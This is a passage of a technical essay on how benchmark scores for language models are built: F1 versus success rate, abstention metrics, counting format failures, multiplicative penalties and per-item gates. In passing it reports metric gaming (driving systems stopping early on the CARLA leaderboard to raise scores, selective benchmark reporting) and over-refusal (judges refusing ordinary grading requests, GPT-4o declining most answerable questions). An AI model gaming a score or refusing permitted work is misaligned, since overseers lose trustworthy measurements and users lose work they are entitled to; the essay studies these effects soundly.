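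The objection that half a point is arbitrary is fair when nobody knows how much harm an error does. But an evaluator with a rough estimate of the harm can choose a fixed penalty to reflect it, which c@1 doesn't allow because a system's success rate doesn't measure the harm its errors cause.

### Other scores with the same name

Some F1 scores measure a model's decisions to abstain instead of its answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, false premises or missing information, and labels each question by whether the model should abstain. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, and abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

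The same behavior can score well on abstention F1 and poorly on SimpleQA's F1, or the reverse. If half of the questions call for abstention, a model that always abstains has an abstention F1 of 67% but a SimpleQA F1 of zero. A model that answers every question has an abstention F1 of zero, however many answers it gets right. Abstention F1 ignores whether answers are correct, so a model could have a perfect score even if every answer it gave was wrong.

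Kirichenko and colleagues therefore measure the correctness of answers separately. They found no consistent relationship between accuracy and abstention. More accurate models abstained better on arithmetic problems with missing information but worse on questions about recent events. The researchers report mainly recall because precision was generally high. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but a model that always abstains would get perfect recall.

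Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use abstention F1 as their primary measure and also report accuracy. They train models by reinforcement learning, and one version of their reward raised average abstention F1 from 72.45 to 72.60 but lowered accuracy from 67.07 to 66.31. Both changes are small and come from a single training run, but reporting only abstention F1 would have hidden the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues then changed the method to protect accuracy.

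Another F1 measures how well training has taught a model to abstain. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) call a question "known" if the model answered it correctly before training and "unknown" if it did not. After training, they compute one F1 for how well the model still answers the known questions and another for how well it abstains on the unknown ones. Their reliability F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

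They proposed it to replace the Reliability Score from *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). That score is a weighted average of the success rate and "truthfulness", the share of questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer. The weight on truthfulness is the share of questions the model answered. Xu and colleagues intended this weighting to push a model that answers nearly everything toward caution and a model that rarely answers toward trying more often.

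The definition simplifies to

Reliability Score = success rate + a(1 − a)

where a is the abstention rate. The second term is largest when the model abstains on exactly half of the questions, whichever half that is. Once a model abstains more often than that, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises its score. An and Xu illustrate this with a test made up entirely of unknown questions. A model that correctly abstains on all of them scores 0, while one that abstains on half and gets the other half wrong scores 0.25.

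The problem also affects the main result in Xu and colleagues' paper. Their best model on arithmetic questions had a success rate of 31.9% and abstained on 56.2% of the questions, for a score of 56.5. If it had answered another 6.2% of the questions wrongly instead of abstaining on them, its score would have risen to 56.9.

The reliability F1 does not reward errors in this way, but it has other problems. In the test with only unknown questions, An and Xu give the perfect abstainer a score of 1 and the other model 0.67, using only the abstention half of their formula. The full formula is undefined for the perfect abstainer, because it divides zero by zero, and gives the other model a score of 0.

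The score also has no category for a question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward. On the dataset that An and Xu used for training, their method raised a Llama model's success rate from 48.8% to 59.4%, so more than a tenth of the questions must have gone from wrong to right. A rival method lowered the success rate to 40.5% but scored higher on reliability F1, 79.0 against 74.3. An and Xu acknowledge that the score suits only comparisons of a model before and after training, because it requires knowing what the model could answer beforehand.

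*Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark of short questions about safety, defines the F-score as Wei and colleagues do for SimpleQA, but calls it "accuracy" in the rest of the paper. A reader who skipped the definition would mistake the score for the success rate, or perhaps for attempted accuracy.

### F1 or plain success rate

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SimpleQA, cuts the original 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates and easy questions, and corrects answers. It follows Wei and colleagues in ranking models by F1. The results for four of the 13 models tested show the effect of ranking this way.

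| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 11.1 |

The last two rows support the use of F1. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 Nano gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. It therefore has a higher F1 score, although the two models have the same success rate.

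The first two rows show a weakness of F1. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have practically the same F1, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earned one point, the two models would tie when each wrong answer lost about 0.16 points. They are therefore equally good only for a user who would accept about six more wrong answers to get one more right answer. Using F1 to compare them implicitly assumes this tradeoff.

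The grader's rules affect F1 as well. The original SimpleQA grader marks a reply as wrong if it lists several possible answers without choosing one. Haas and colleagues changed this to "not attempted", so that listing guesses would bring no benefit. The change halves what such a reply adds to the denominator of F1.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for national use, also scores SimpleQA Verified by F1. Its stated reason is that F1 balances attempting everything against answering only when confident, so that abstention is "neither free nor fatal". That is accurate, but a fixed penalty has the same effect and lets the evaluator decide how heavily to penalize an abstention relative to an error.

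The research organization Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports the plain success rate. It says on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it prefers this measure "for interpretability". A success rate of 40% means that the model got 40% of the questions right, whereas an F1 of 40 could result from many combinations of correct answers and abstentions.

Ranking by success rate would normally favor models that guess. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling every model that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and that it should give a single best guess. Epoch AI chose this wording after trying nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models. It also retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

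The earlier results depended heavily on how willing each model was to answer. With no instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. F1 would not have removed that effect, because a model that declines 82% of the questions can't have an F1 above 30.5, even if every answer it gives is right. On average, the models that Epoch AI retested went from declining 15% of the questions to declining under 1%.

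With so few abstentions, the choice between the formulas hardly matters. F1, success rate and attempted accuracy are equal when a model answers everything, and if it leaves 1% of the questions blank, its F1 is only about 0.5% higher than its success rate (40.2 instead of 40, for example). The difference in prompts matters more. Epoch AI's version gives a cleaner measure of what a model can recall, but it provides no evidence of whether the model would have declined the questions it got wrong.

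## Format failures and where they are counted

In the F1 scores for models A, B and C, format failures counted as unanswered questions. This choice hardly affects A, which has 20 format failures, or B, which has 10. Model C has 250, so its rank depends on how the evaluator counts them. The right way to count them depends on why the grader could not read the outputs.

### Three causes of an unreadable output

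A response can score zero because the model didn't follow the formatting instructions, because the grader recognized too few ways of writing an answer, or because something such as a length limit or a policy refusal stopped the model before it answered. The first problem calls for a better model, the second for a better grader, and the third often for different settings.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models and found examples of all three. On one benchmark, the same outputs from Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the grader required an exact match with the reference and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

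Other failures came from the settings. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because some letters the grader extracted from the error messages matched the correct answers by chance. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark stopped each output at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off before it had finished reasoning. Fixing this raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

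Errors caused by a badly written prompt can look like failures to follow instructions. The prompt for CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, showed the required format with a placeholder where the answer should go. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, two models returned mostly empty outputs, and a fourth model continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid responses once the researchers removed the placeholder.

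Berriche and colleagues separate some of these causes by distinguishing re-scoring stored outputs from generating new ones. If a new extraction rule changes the score on stored outputs, the old rule caused the difference. Changing the prompt or the length limit requires new outputs, which may differ in other ways too.

### Strict and lenient extraction

Strict extraction accepts an answer only in the prescribed form. Lenient extraction searches the rest of the reply for the answer, or uses a language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the reference answer.

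Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, scored responses both with and without a format requirement. They translated eight English benchmarks into Bengali and ran 10 open models in both languages. Their strict score counted a response as correct only if it began with the correct answer. They also measured a response error rate, the share of responses that did not begin with any valid answer, right or wrong. A language model judged whether each response was equivalent to the reference answer, regardless of format.

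The table shows averages over nine sets of questions. The last column is the average strict score divided by the average share of responses that began with a valid answer.

| Model and language | Response error rate | Strict score | Judge's score | Strict score on readable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 73.3% | 17.0% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, English | 49.4% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
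| DeepSeek-R1 70B, Bengali | 20.0% | 63.8% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, English | 0.9% | 89.5% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Bengali | 24.7% | 59.9% | 76.7% | 79.5% |

In English, DeepSeek-R1 70B had the second-lowest strict score of the 10 models but the highest judge score. It often wrote out its reasoning before the answer, which broke the required format. It did this more in English than in Bengali, so its strict score was 17.9 points higher in Bengali even though its judge score was 5.7 points lower. For Qwen2.5 72B, the gap between the languages was 8.9 points with the judge and 29.5 with strict scoring.

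Across all 10 models, the average gap was 18.0 points on the strict score and 16.9 from the judge, so the format failures distorted comparisons between models much more than they distorted the average. In an earlier draft, the researchers had concluded that Mistral consistently underperformed. They now attribute much of that finding to the strict matching.

The judge also made mistakes. It gave Qwen2.5 72B a lower English score than the strict method did, so it was not simply more lenient. On the English version of HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues, seven models had strict scores between 58% and 91%, but the judge gave them between 35% and 42%. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge failed to match short answer labels to the full text of the continuation. They did not check the judge against human graders or a second model. The response error rate does not depend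 on the judge, so it is more reliable evidence that format was a problem.

An evaluator can check a judge by having people review a sample of its decisions. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to grade open-ended answers about engineering drawings, and human reviewers agreed with the majority decision on 95.6% of 90 sampled responses. That supports using those judges on that benchmark, but HellaSwag shows that a judge's reliability can vary between sets of questions.

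Simpler lenient methods can also misread answers. In the cybersecurity audit, one benchmark's extractor took the first option letter in a reply as the answer. Primus-Merged tended to write explanations, and the first letter in them was not necessarily its answer. The model scored 48 points below comparable models.

Strict extraction had lowered mathematics scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-graded the mathematics results of all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with a better answer parser, Math-Verify, and scores on those problems rose by 4.66 points on average. The old parser had marked many correct answers wrong because the models wrote them in a different notation.

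### A correct refusal without the right words

Strict matching is especially unreliable when the correct response is a refusal, because a refusal can take many forms. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 82 research tasks. In one, a supervisor asks the agent to change a measured accuracy from 0.71 to 0.85 to fit a hypothesis. The agent should leave the data unchanged and explain its refusal in a written response.

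Kimi K2.6 wrote "I did not make this change" and called such alterations scientific misconduct. But the grader searched for phrases such as "cannot," "refuse" and "not modify," found none of them, and failed the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 passed with a response that began by saying it "did not modify" the file.

This single documented case does not show how often correct refusals failed. Of the 20 combinations of model and agent software, 12 failed the task. On average, those 12 passed just over half of its five checks, while Kimi K2.6 passed four, so missing keywords cannot explain all the failures. Wang and colleagues chose pattern matching to keep the grading reproducible, and acknowledge that it made the grading less robust.

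In an example from the same suite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a software fault, but its written answer broke off mid-sentence, before it reached the proposed fix that the grader required. Here the grader was right that the answer was incomplete, although the failure is weak evidence about whether the model understood the fault.

### Refusals recorded as parse failures

A refusal can also look like a format failure when refusing is the wrong response. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models as judges that grade text by choosing from a fixed set of labels. They gave each judge the same item with two wordings of the same instruction and measured how often its verdicts agreed. They recorded each response as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and counted it as a refusal only if the model's provider had flagged it as declined.

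In one task, the judges chose which of two passages from a medical collection better answered a query. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests and gave malformed output on another 22.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 judges refused none. Counting Sonnet's refusals as parse failures would have raised its malformed rate to about 47%. A developer might then have worked on its formatting when about half of the failures were refusals.

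Bellibatlu and colleagues count malformed output as a disagreement because the model completed a response, but they exclude refusals because the provider stopped the model before it gave a verdict. Treating "refused" as a third label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would get a perfect self-agreement score.

Excluding refusals also has a drawback, because a judge that refuses sensitive items is then scored only on the rest. So the researchers also compare judges on the items that all of them answered, and report a version in which every refusal counts as a disagreement.

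The method depends on the providers' refusal flags, which use different terms. A program that recognizes only one provider's term would report a refusal rate of zero for the others. A refusal written in prose without a flag would still count as malformed, so the published refusal rates may be too low.

### Four ways to count a format failure

An evaluator can count a format failure as a wrong answer, as an abstention, as missing data (removing the item from that model's test) or as a separate category. The first three options give the following results in the worked example.

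| Format failures counted as | A: F1 | B: F1 | C: F1 | A: success rate | B: success rate | C: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 50.5 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Wrong attempts | 50.0 | 53.0 | 46.2 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Missing data | 51.0 | 53.7 | 62.1 | 51.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |

C ranks second on F1 if its format failures count as not attempted, last if they count as wrong, and first if they are removed, although its behavior is the same in every row. Its success rate is the same in the first two rows, but removing the failures moves it from second to first by that measure too.

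A score with a fixed error penalty also depends on how format failures are counted. With a penalty of one point, counting them as wrong lowers C's total from 200 to −50, which puts C last.

Some of C's unreadable outputs may contain correct answers. If a better parser could read all 250 as attempts and 67 of them (27%) were correct, C would overtake B on F1, provided that B's 10 failures were all wrong. That 27% is well below the 64.3% accuracy of C's readable answers, so the case for ranking C last is weak until someone has looked at the unreadable outputs.

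If an output contains no usable answer, whether to count it as wrong or not attempted depends on how the program receiving it handles it. If the program detects that the output is invalid, it can reject it and try again, so the user gets a delay or no answer instead of a false one, which is closer to an abstention. If the program misreads the output and passes it on, the harm is the same as from a wrong answer.

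Treating format failures as missing data assumes that the unreadable responses would have split into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the same proportions as the readable ones. In Bhowmik and colleagues' study, the score calculated this way was within about a point of the judge's score for Mistral 7B in English, even though nearly three quarters of the responses were unreadable. For DeepSeek-R1 70B in Bengali, it was about eight points below the judge's score.

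The assumption fails badly when very few readable responses remain. One cybersecurity task asks models to identify the weakness behind a vulnerability. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to its 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded the other 998, so the reported score was 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues ran the task with standardized prompts, settings and grading, so neither earlier figure measured its ability well.

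A second benchmark in the audit also dropped unreadable answers from a task on rating the severity of vulnerabilities. This affected nine of the 10 models. Giving those answers the worst possible score lowered the nine models' results by a median of 55.9 points.

Counting format failures separately avoids both assumptions and shows which comparisons are safe. Depending on what the unreadable outputs contain, A's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 52%, B's from 40% to 41% and C's from 45% to 70%. B is therefore last, but the order of A and C is unknown. An evaluator who needs a complete ranking can use a single score, state how it counts failures, publish the failure rate beside it and keep the raw outputs so that others can re-score them.

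Berriche and colleagues recommend these last two steps. Under their standardized procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Because they also changed prompts and length limits, this shows the effect of the whole procedure, not of extraction alone.

### Whether format belongs in the score

The best argument for scoring format is that software often has to read the output. A program that enters invoices into a database, for example, needs each value in the right field. On this view, producing a valid format is part of the task.

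*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields and data types that the answer must contain. The models had to answer in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data. The overall score is the simple average of seven measures, reduced in proportion to the test records that a model did not complete.

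Four of the seven measures mainly concern structure: whether the JSON is valid and fits the schema, whether the expected fields are present, how closely the structure matches, and whether the data types are right. The other three concern content: the share of values that match exactly, a version of this with partial credit, and the share of responses that are correct in full. The last column below is the average of the three content measures.

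| Model | Overall | Valid JSON | Exact values | Fully correct | Content average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.870 | 0.993 | 0.798 | 0.469 | 0.712 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.861 | 0.965 | 0.804 | 0.508 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.801 | 0.500 | 0.721 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.860 | 0.972 | 0.796 | 0.498 | 0.717 |

GPT-5.4 leads with 0.870, although fewer than half of its responses are fully correct. The four structural measures, all above 0.98, contribute 0.565 to its score. On content alone it would be fourth, behind the other three models in the table. Two of the structural measures, valid JSON and correct data types, have identical published values for all 21 models, so the average effectively counts one result twice.

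The content measures already penalize bad formatting, because a response that does not fit the schema gets zero for its values. That is enough for a user whose software rejects invalid responses. Adding four structural measures penalizes the same failure again and raises every model's score for something most of them do almost perfectly. (Multiplying a success rate by a validity rate can cause similar double counting.) Singh and colleagues treat the share of exact values as their primary measure and stress that valid JSON often contains wrong values. These errors are harder to catch than invalid JSON because the software accepts them.

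The reduction for incomplete tests also affects the ranking. Phi-4 could not take the 115 tests based on meeting transcripts because the transcripts were too long for it. The average of its seven measures is about 0.850, which would put it ninth, but the reduction lowers its score to 0.831 and puts it 18th. The higher figure is too favorable to Phi-4 because it leaves out the transcript tests, which were the hardest part of the benchmark for the other models. The lower figure in effect gives Phi-4 zero on those tests. The researchers also have a stake in the ranking, since they use Interfaze email addresses and Interfaze-Beta is sixth.

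The argument for counting format failures separately is that a developer can often fix them without changing the model. On the transcript tests, Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid responses rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its share of exact values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Invalid responses get zero, and the share of exact values among valid responses stayed at about 28%, so nearly all of the gain in exact values came from having more valid responses. The fix doesn't always work, since GPT-5.4's share of valid responses fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

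Format also matters less when a person reads the answer, or when a benchmark is meant to measure knowledge. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks aimed to test format compliance, so models that lost points for formatting were losing them for something the benchmarks were not designed to measure. It makes sense to give unusable responses zero on a benchmark like Singh and colleagues', but on a knowledge test it makes more sense to extract answers leniently and report the format failure rate separately.

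The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software functions, counts an unreadable call as incorrect. Since 2025 it has also varied the format that the prompt asks for and measured how much accuracy changes. It reports this format sensitivity but leaves it out of the overall score.

Irrelevant calls affect the overall score. Some of the leaderboard's questions offer only functions that don't suit the request, and a model passes by calling none of them. A format failure can help a model pass these questions, as it did in the test that *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes.

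## Multiplicative penalties

An evaluator who wants format failures and abstentions to lower a model's score can multiply the success rate by the share of outputs free of each:

S = success rate × (1 − format failure rate) × (1 − abstention rate)

| Model | Success rate | 1 − format failure rate | 1 − abstention rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.990 | 0.510 | 0.202 |
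| C | 0.450 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.321 |

Model B ranks first on F1 and under a penalty of one point per error. Under the multiplicative penalty, it comes last by a wide margin, scoring less than half as much as A, even though A gives almost five times as many wrong answers.

### Properties of a product

Multiplying the factors makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero, so a product can enforce a requirement that a weighted sum can't. Under the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a model whose every output broke the format would still score 0.2 for never abstaining.

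The same proportional change in any factor has the same effect on the score. Raising B's success rate by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44, increases its score by 10%, and so does raising the share of items it doesn't abstain on from 0.51 to 0.561. This doesn't hold for the underlying failure rates, since halving the format failure rate raises B's score by 0.5% and C's by 16.7%.

Exponents act as weights. If S = xᵃyᵇ, a 1% rise in x raises the score by about a%, and a small loss in x is offset by a gain in y that is (a/b) × (y/x) times as large. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for detecting procedural errors by conversational agents, combines four measures this way, with exponents that add up to 1. Two of the measures equal 1 minus the ratio of the detector's error to a trivial baseline's. A detector that matches the baseline on either of these therefore scores zero overall, however well it does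 on the other three measures.

### Charging twice

The success rate already gives nothing for an abstention or a format failure. Multiplying by the other two factors charges the model for them again. If a model has no format failures and abstains on a share u of the items, its success rate is its attempted accuracy times (1 − u), so the product is

S = attempted accuracy × (1 − u)²

A model that abstains on half of the items keeps a quarter of its attempted accuracy instead of half.

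An evaluator could penalize failures only once by starting from attempted accuracy. The scores would then be 0.500 for A, 0.404 for B and 0.458 for C, which are almost exactly the success rates, so this version adds practically nothing to them.

As in the earlier weighted sum, a wrong answer then scores higher than an abstention. If B replaced all 490 of its abstentions with wrong answers, its errors would rise from 100 to 590, but its score would rise from 0.202 to 0.396 and overtake C's. The confidence threshold for answering is minus the success rate divided by the share not abstained, or about −78% for B. A smaller exponent on the abstention factor weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. With an exponent of 0.1, the same replacement would still raise B's score from 0.370 to 0.396.

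An evaluator might want to penalize format failures more than wrong answers, because an unreadable output can stop the program that receives it. But in a product, the size of the extra penalty depends on the model's other results. When one percentage point of items changes from wrong answers to format failures, A loses 0.50 points and B loses 0.20. A weighted sum keeps the extra penalty constant. In the composite that Giummarra and colleagues use, an unreadable answer to a mathematics problem always scores 0.20 lower than a readable wrong one.

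### METEOR's penalty for word order

A multiplicative penalty avoids the double charge if it measures something that the first factor ignores. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, introduced an early example for machine translation. Their metric matches the words of a translation to those of a human reference and calculates precision P (the share of the translation's words that match) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that match). It combines them in an F-beta score with β = 3, so recall has nine times the weight of precision:

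Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

Neither rate depends on word order, so the metric groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where the words in each chunk are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. It then multiplies Fmean by 1 − 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³.

In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the translation is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference has "then" before "spoke". All six words of the translation match, in two chunks. Precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and Fmean is 0.870. The penalty lowers this by 1.9%, to 0.853. A translation with all the right words but no two of them together in the right order would score 0.5, because the penalty can never remove more than half of Fmean.

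Banerjee and Lavie chose the penalty's parameters after some experimentation and had not yet optimized them. For seven Chinese-to-English systems, Fmean had a correlation of 0.952 with human judgments, and the penalty raised it to 0.964. With only seven systems, this gain is weak evidence for the word-order penalty. BLEU, an older metric with a multiplicative penalty for short translations, had a correlation of 0.817. Most of METEOR's advantage over BLEU came from recall, which alone had a correlation of 0.941.

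### Products of averages and gates on each item

Multiplying two average rates is different from requiring each item to meet both conditions. Suppose two models each write ten programs, of which five work and five are secure. The first model's five working programs are also its five secure ones, while none of the second model's working programs are secure. Multiplying the averages gives both models 0.25. A gate, which gives an item credit only if it meets every condition, gives the first model 0.5 and the second 0.

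The share of items that pass both conditions equals the product of the two rates plus the covariance between them. The product is therefore right only when passing one condition is unrelated to passing the other. Published results include cases where this is nearly true and cases where it is far from true:

| System | Working | Secure | Product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, plain prompt | 70.9% | 52.3% | 37.1% | 49.9% |
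| Gemma 4 with CodeGuarder | 61.0% | 60.0% | 36.6% | 53.1% |
| Codex, Python | 46.7% | 50.7% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude Code, JavaScript | 10.6% | 26.6% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

The first two rows come from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which tested models on 119 tasks with five attempts at each. CodeGuarder adds examples of vulnerable and corrected code to the prompt. The plain prompt has a slightly higher product, but CodeGuarder produced more programs that were both working and secure. It produced fewer working programs overall because working but insecure ones fell from 21.0% of the total to 7.9%. The product penalizes CodeGuarder for that fall, even though those programs would have been useless to a user who needs secure code.

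The other two rows come from *DualGauge* (2025), which tested coding agents on 307 tasks. In these rows the product is close to the true joint rate, though slightly too high for Claude Code in JavaScript. A reader who has only the two averages can't tell how far the product is from the joint rate.

A gate is well suited to scoring secure code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program that just returns a constant may pass every security test because it never reaches the vulnerable operation. A gate can also block credit for work that only looks right. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent plans the path of a cutting machine, and the plan earns credit for matching the target shape only if it first passes a check for collisions and unwanted cuts.

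A gate has the drawback of treating a near miss like a complete failure. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications* keeps the gate as its primary measure but also reports a score that depends on the fraction of functional tests passed. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests low-level programs that agents write for AI chips, gives programs fixed credit for compiling and for each test case they pass. It adds credit for speed only on the cases they pass.

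*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) applies a gate to abstention, multiplying each example's score by 1 if the model chose correctly between answering and declining, and by 0 otherwise. An appropriate abstention can therefore earn credit, whereas the factor (1 − abstention rate) lowers the score for every abstention. The overall score still depends on how the examples are weighted. In a balanced version, the 17.4% of examples where the model should decline carry 40% of the weight, and one of them can count about twelve times as much as an answerable example.

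### RefusalBench's product score

*RefusalBench* tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive are flawed, and whether they identify the flaw. Its Hierarchical Refusal Score multiplies the F1 for deciding when to decline by category accuracy, which is the share of correct refusals where the model gave the right reason. A model therefore scores well only if it both declines when it should and identifies the flaw.

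Multiplying the scores penalizes a model that declines everything and always gives the same reason. In the single-document version of the benchmark, about two thirds of the items call for declining, so this model would have a detection F1 of about 0.80. But the items are spread evenly over six kinds of flaw, so its stated reason would be right only about a sixth of the time, and the product would be about 0.13.

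For less extreme models, the product doesn't show which factor is low. A model with a detection F1 of 0.90 and a category accuracy of 0.54 scores 0.49, the same as a model with 0.70 on both. When one factor is low, improving the other also changes the product less. With a category accuracy of 0.2, raising detection F1 from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the product only from 0.12 to 0.18.

GPT-4o's results show why the separate rates matter. It had a high detection F1 on the single-document test, but it wrongly declined 62.8% of the answerable questions, and its category accuracy was 54.1%. A developer would need to make it less cautious and better at identifying flaws, but could not see either problem from the product alone.

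*RefusalBench* also reports refusal accuracy, an item-level gate that gives the share of unanswerable questions the model declined for the right reason. Refusal accuracy equals recall times category accuracy. The product of F1 and category accuracy also penalizes needless refusals. On the multi-document test, DeepSeek-R1 led Claude 4 Opus on refusal accuracy by 47.4% to 45.9%, but Claude led on the product by 50.3 to 49.1. Both gaps are small, and the standard error of DeepSeek-R1's refusal accuracy is 1.9 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

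### When a product rewards doing less

The product at the start of this section encourages models to answer more. A product can also encourage a system to attempt less, if one factor falls as the system attempts more. This happened on the leaderboard for CARLA, a simulator for testing self-driving systems. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a route's score was the percentage completed times an infraction penalty. The penalty started at 1, and each infraction multiplied it by a coefficient, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light.

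Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the consequence. Suppose the penalty shrinks by a factor I for each kilometer driven. After a fraction x of a route of L kilometers, the expected score is roughly

100 × x × I^(xL)

This is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). For their system, with I = 0.43 and L = 10.3, the best stopping point was 11.5% of the way along the route, or about 1.2 kilometers. To test this, they made the system stop after about 1.5 kilometers. Its average completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, but its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10.

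None of the competitive entries on the official leaderboard completed more than 18.1% of the routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that they all stopped early in some form, although a system that got stuck would produce the same figure.

The order of averaging also matters. Without early stopping, multiplying the average completion of 68.5% by the average penalty of 0.04 gives about 2.7, nearly three times the actual score of 0.96. The actual score is lower because CARLA multiplies completion by the penalty for each route before averaging, and longer drives collected more infractions.

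In March 2025, CARLA changed the formula because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their systems. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty at 1/(1 + K), where K is the sum of infractions weighted by severity. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the score is proportional to x/(1 + kx), where x is the fraction of the route completed and k is the value of K for a full route. Driving further therefore no longer lowers the expected score, although each extra kilometer adds less than the last. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometer, which makes the score rise in proportion to distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses their version for long routes and the official score for other tests.

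### Penalties for missing results

Developers can do less in another way, by reporting only the benchmarks on which their model does well. FINAL Bench's *ALL Bench Leaderboard 2026* (2026) discourages this by multiplying a model's average by a coverage factor:

Score = average × (N/10)^0.7

where N is the number of results available from a set of ten benchmarks. A model that averages 80 on three of them scores 34.4. Before version 2.2, in March 2026, the exponent was 0.5 and the same model would have scored 43.8.

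An exponent of 0 would ignore the missing results and give a score of 80. An exponent of 1 would count them as zeros, as the Structured Output Benchmark does with tests that a model did not complete, and give a score of 24. The exponent of 0.7 is equivalent to giving this model 14.9 on each of the seven missing tests.

That is low enough to make most results worth reporting, but not all. When a model has four results, a fifth raises its score only if it exceeds about 28% of their average. The leaderboard's notes list five of the ten benchmarks for Nemotron 3 Super, which scored 18.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and averaged 83.6 on the other four. Those four alone give a score of 44.0, and adding Humanity's Last Exam lowers it to 43.4. Under the old exponent, the score would have fallen from 52.9 to 49.9, so the new exponent greatly reduced the reward for leaving out a bad result but did not eliminate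 it. With an exponent of 1, reporting a result could never lower the score.

But a higher exponent makes the score depend more on which tests someone has run. One of the ten is FINAL Bench's own test of self-correction, which it had run on only 15 models, while the leaderboard lists 42 language models. A model that averages 80 on the other nine tests gets a score of 74.3, even if its developer has published all its results. From the score alone, a reader can't tell whether a model averaged 80 on nine tests or 74.3 on all ten.

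The coverage factor also does not depend on which tests are missing. According to the leaderboard, scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 7.0 to 44.9, while many models scored close to the maximum on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The penalty for omitting either test is the same fraction of the average, but omitting Humanity's Last Exam usually raises that average much more.

FINAL Bench also labels each model's coverage as full, moderate or partial, and by default hides models with three results or fewer. A minimum number of results discourages selective reporting without lowering the scores of models that meet it. But averages over different tests still aren't comparable, so a fair comparison of two models would have to use the tests for which both have results.

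## Logarithms, geometric means and reciprocals

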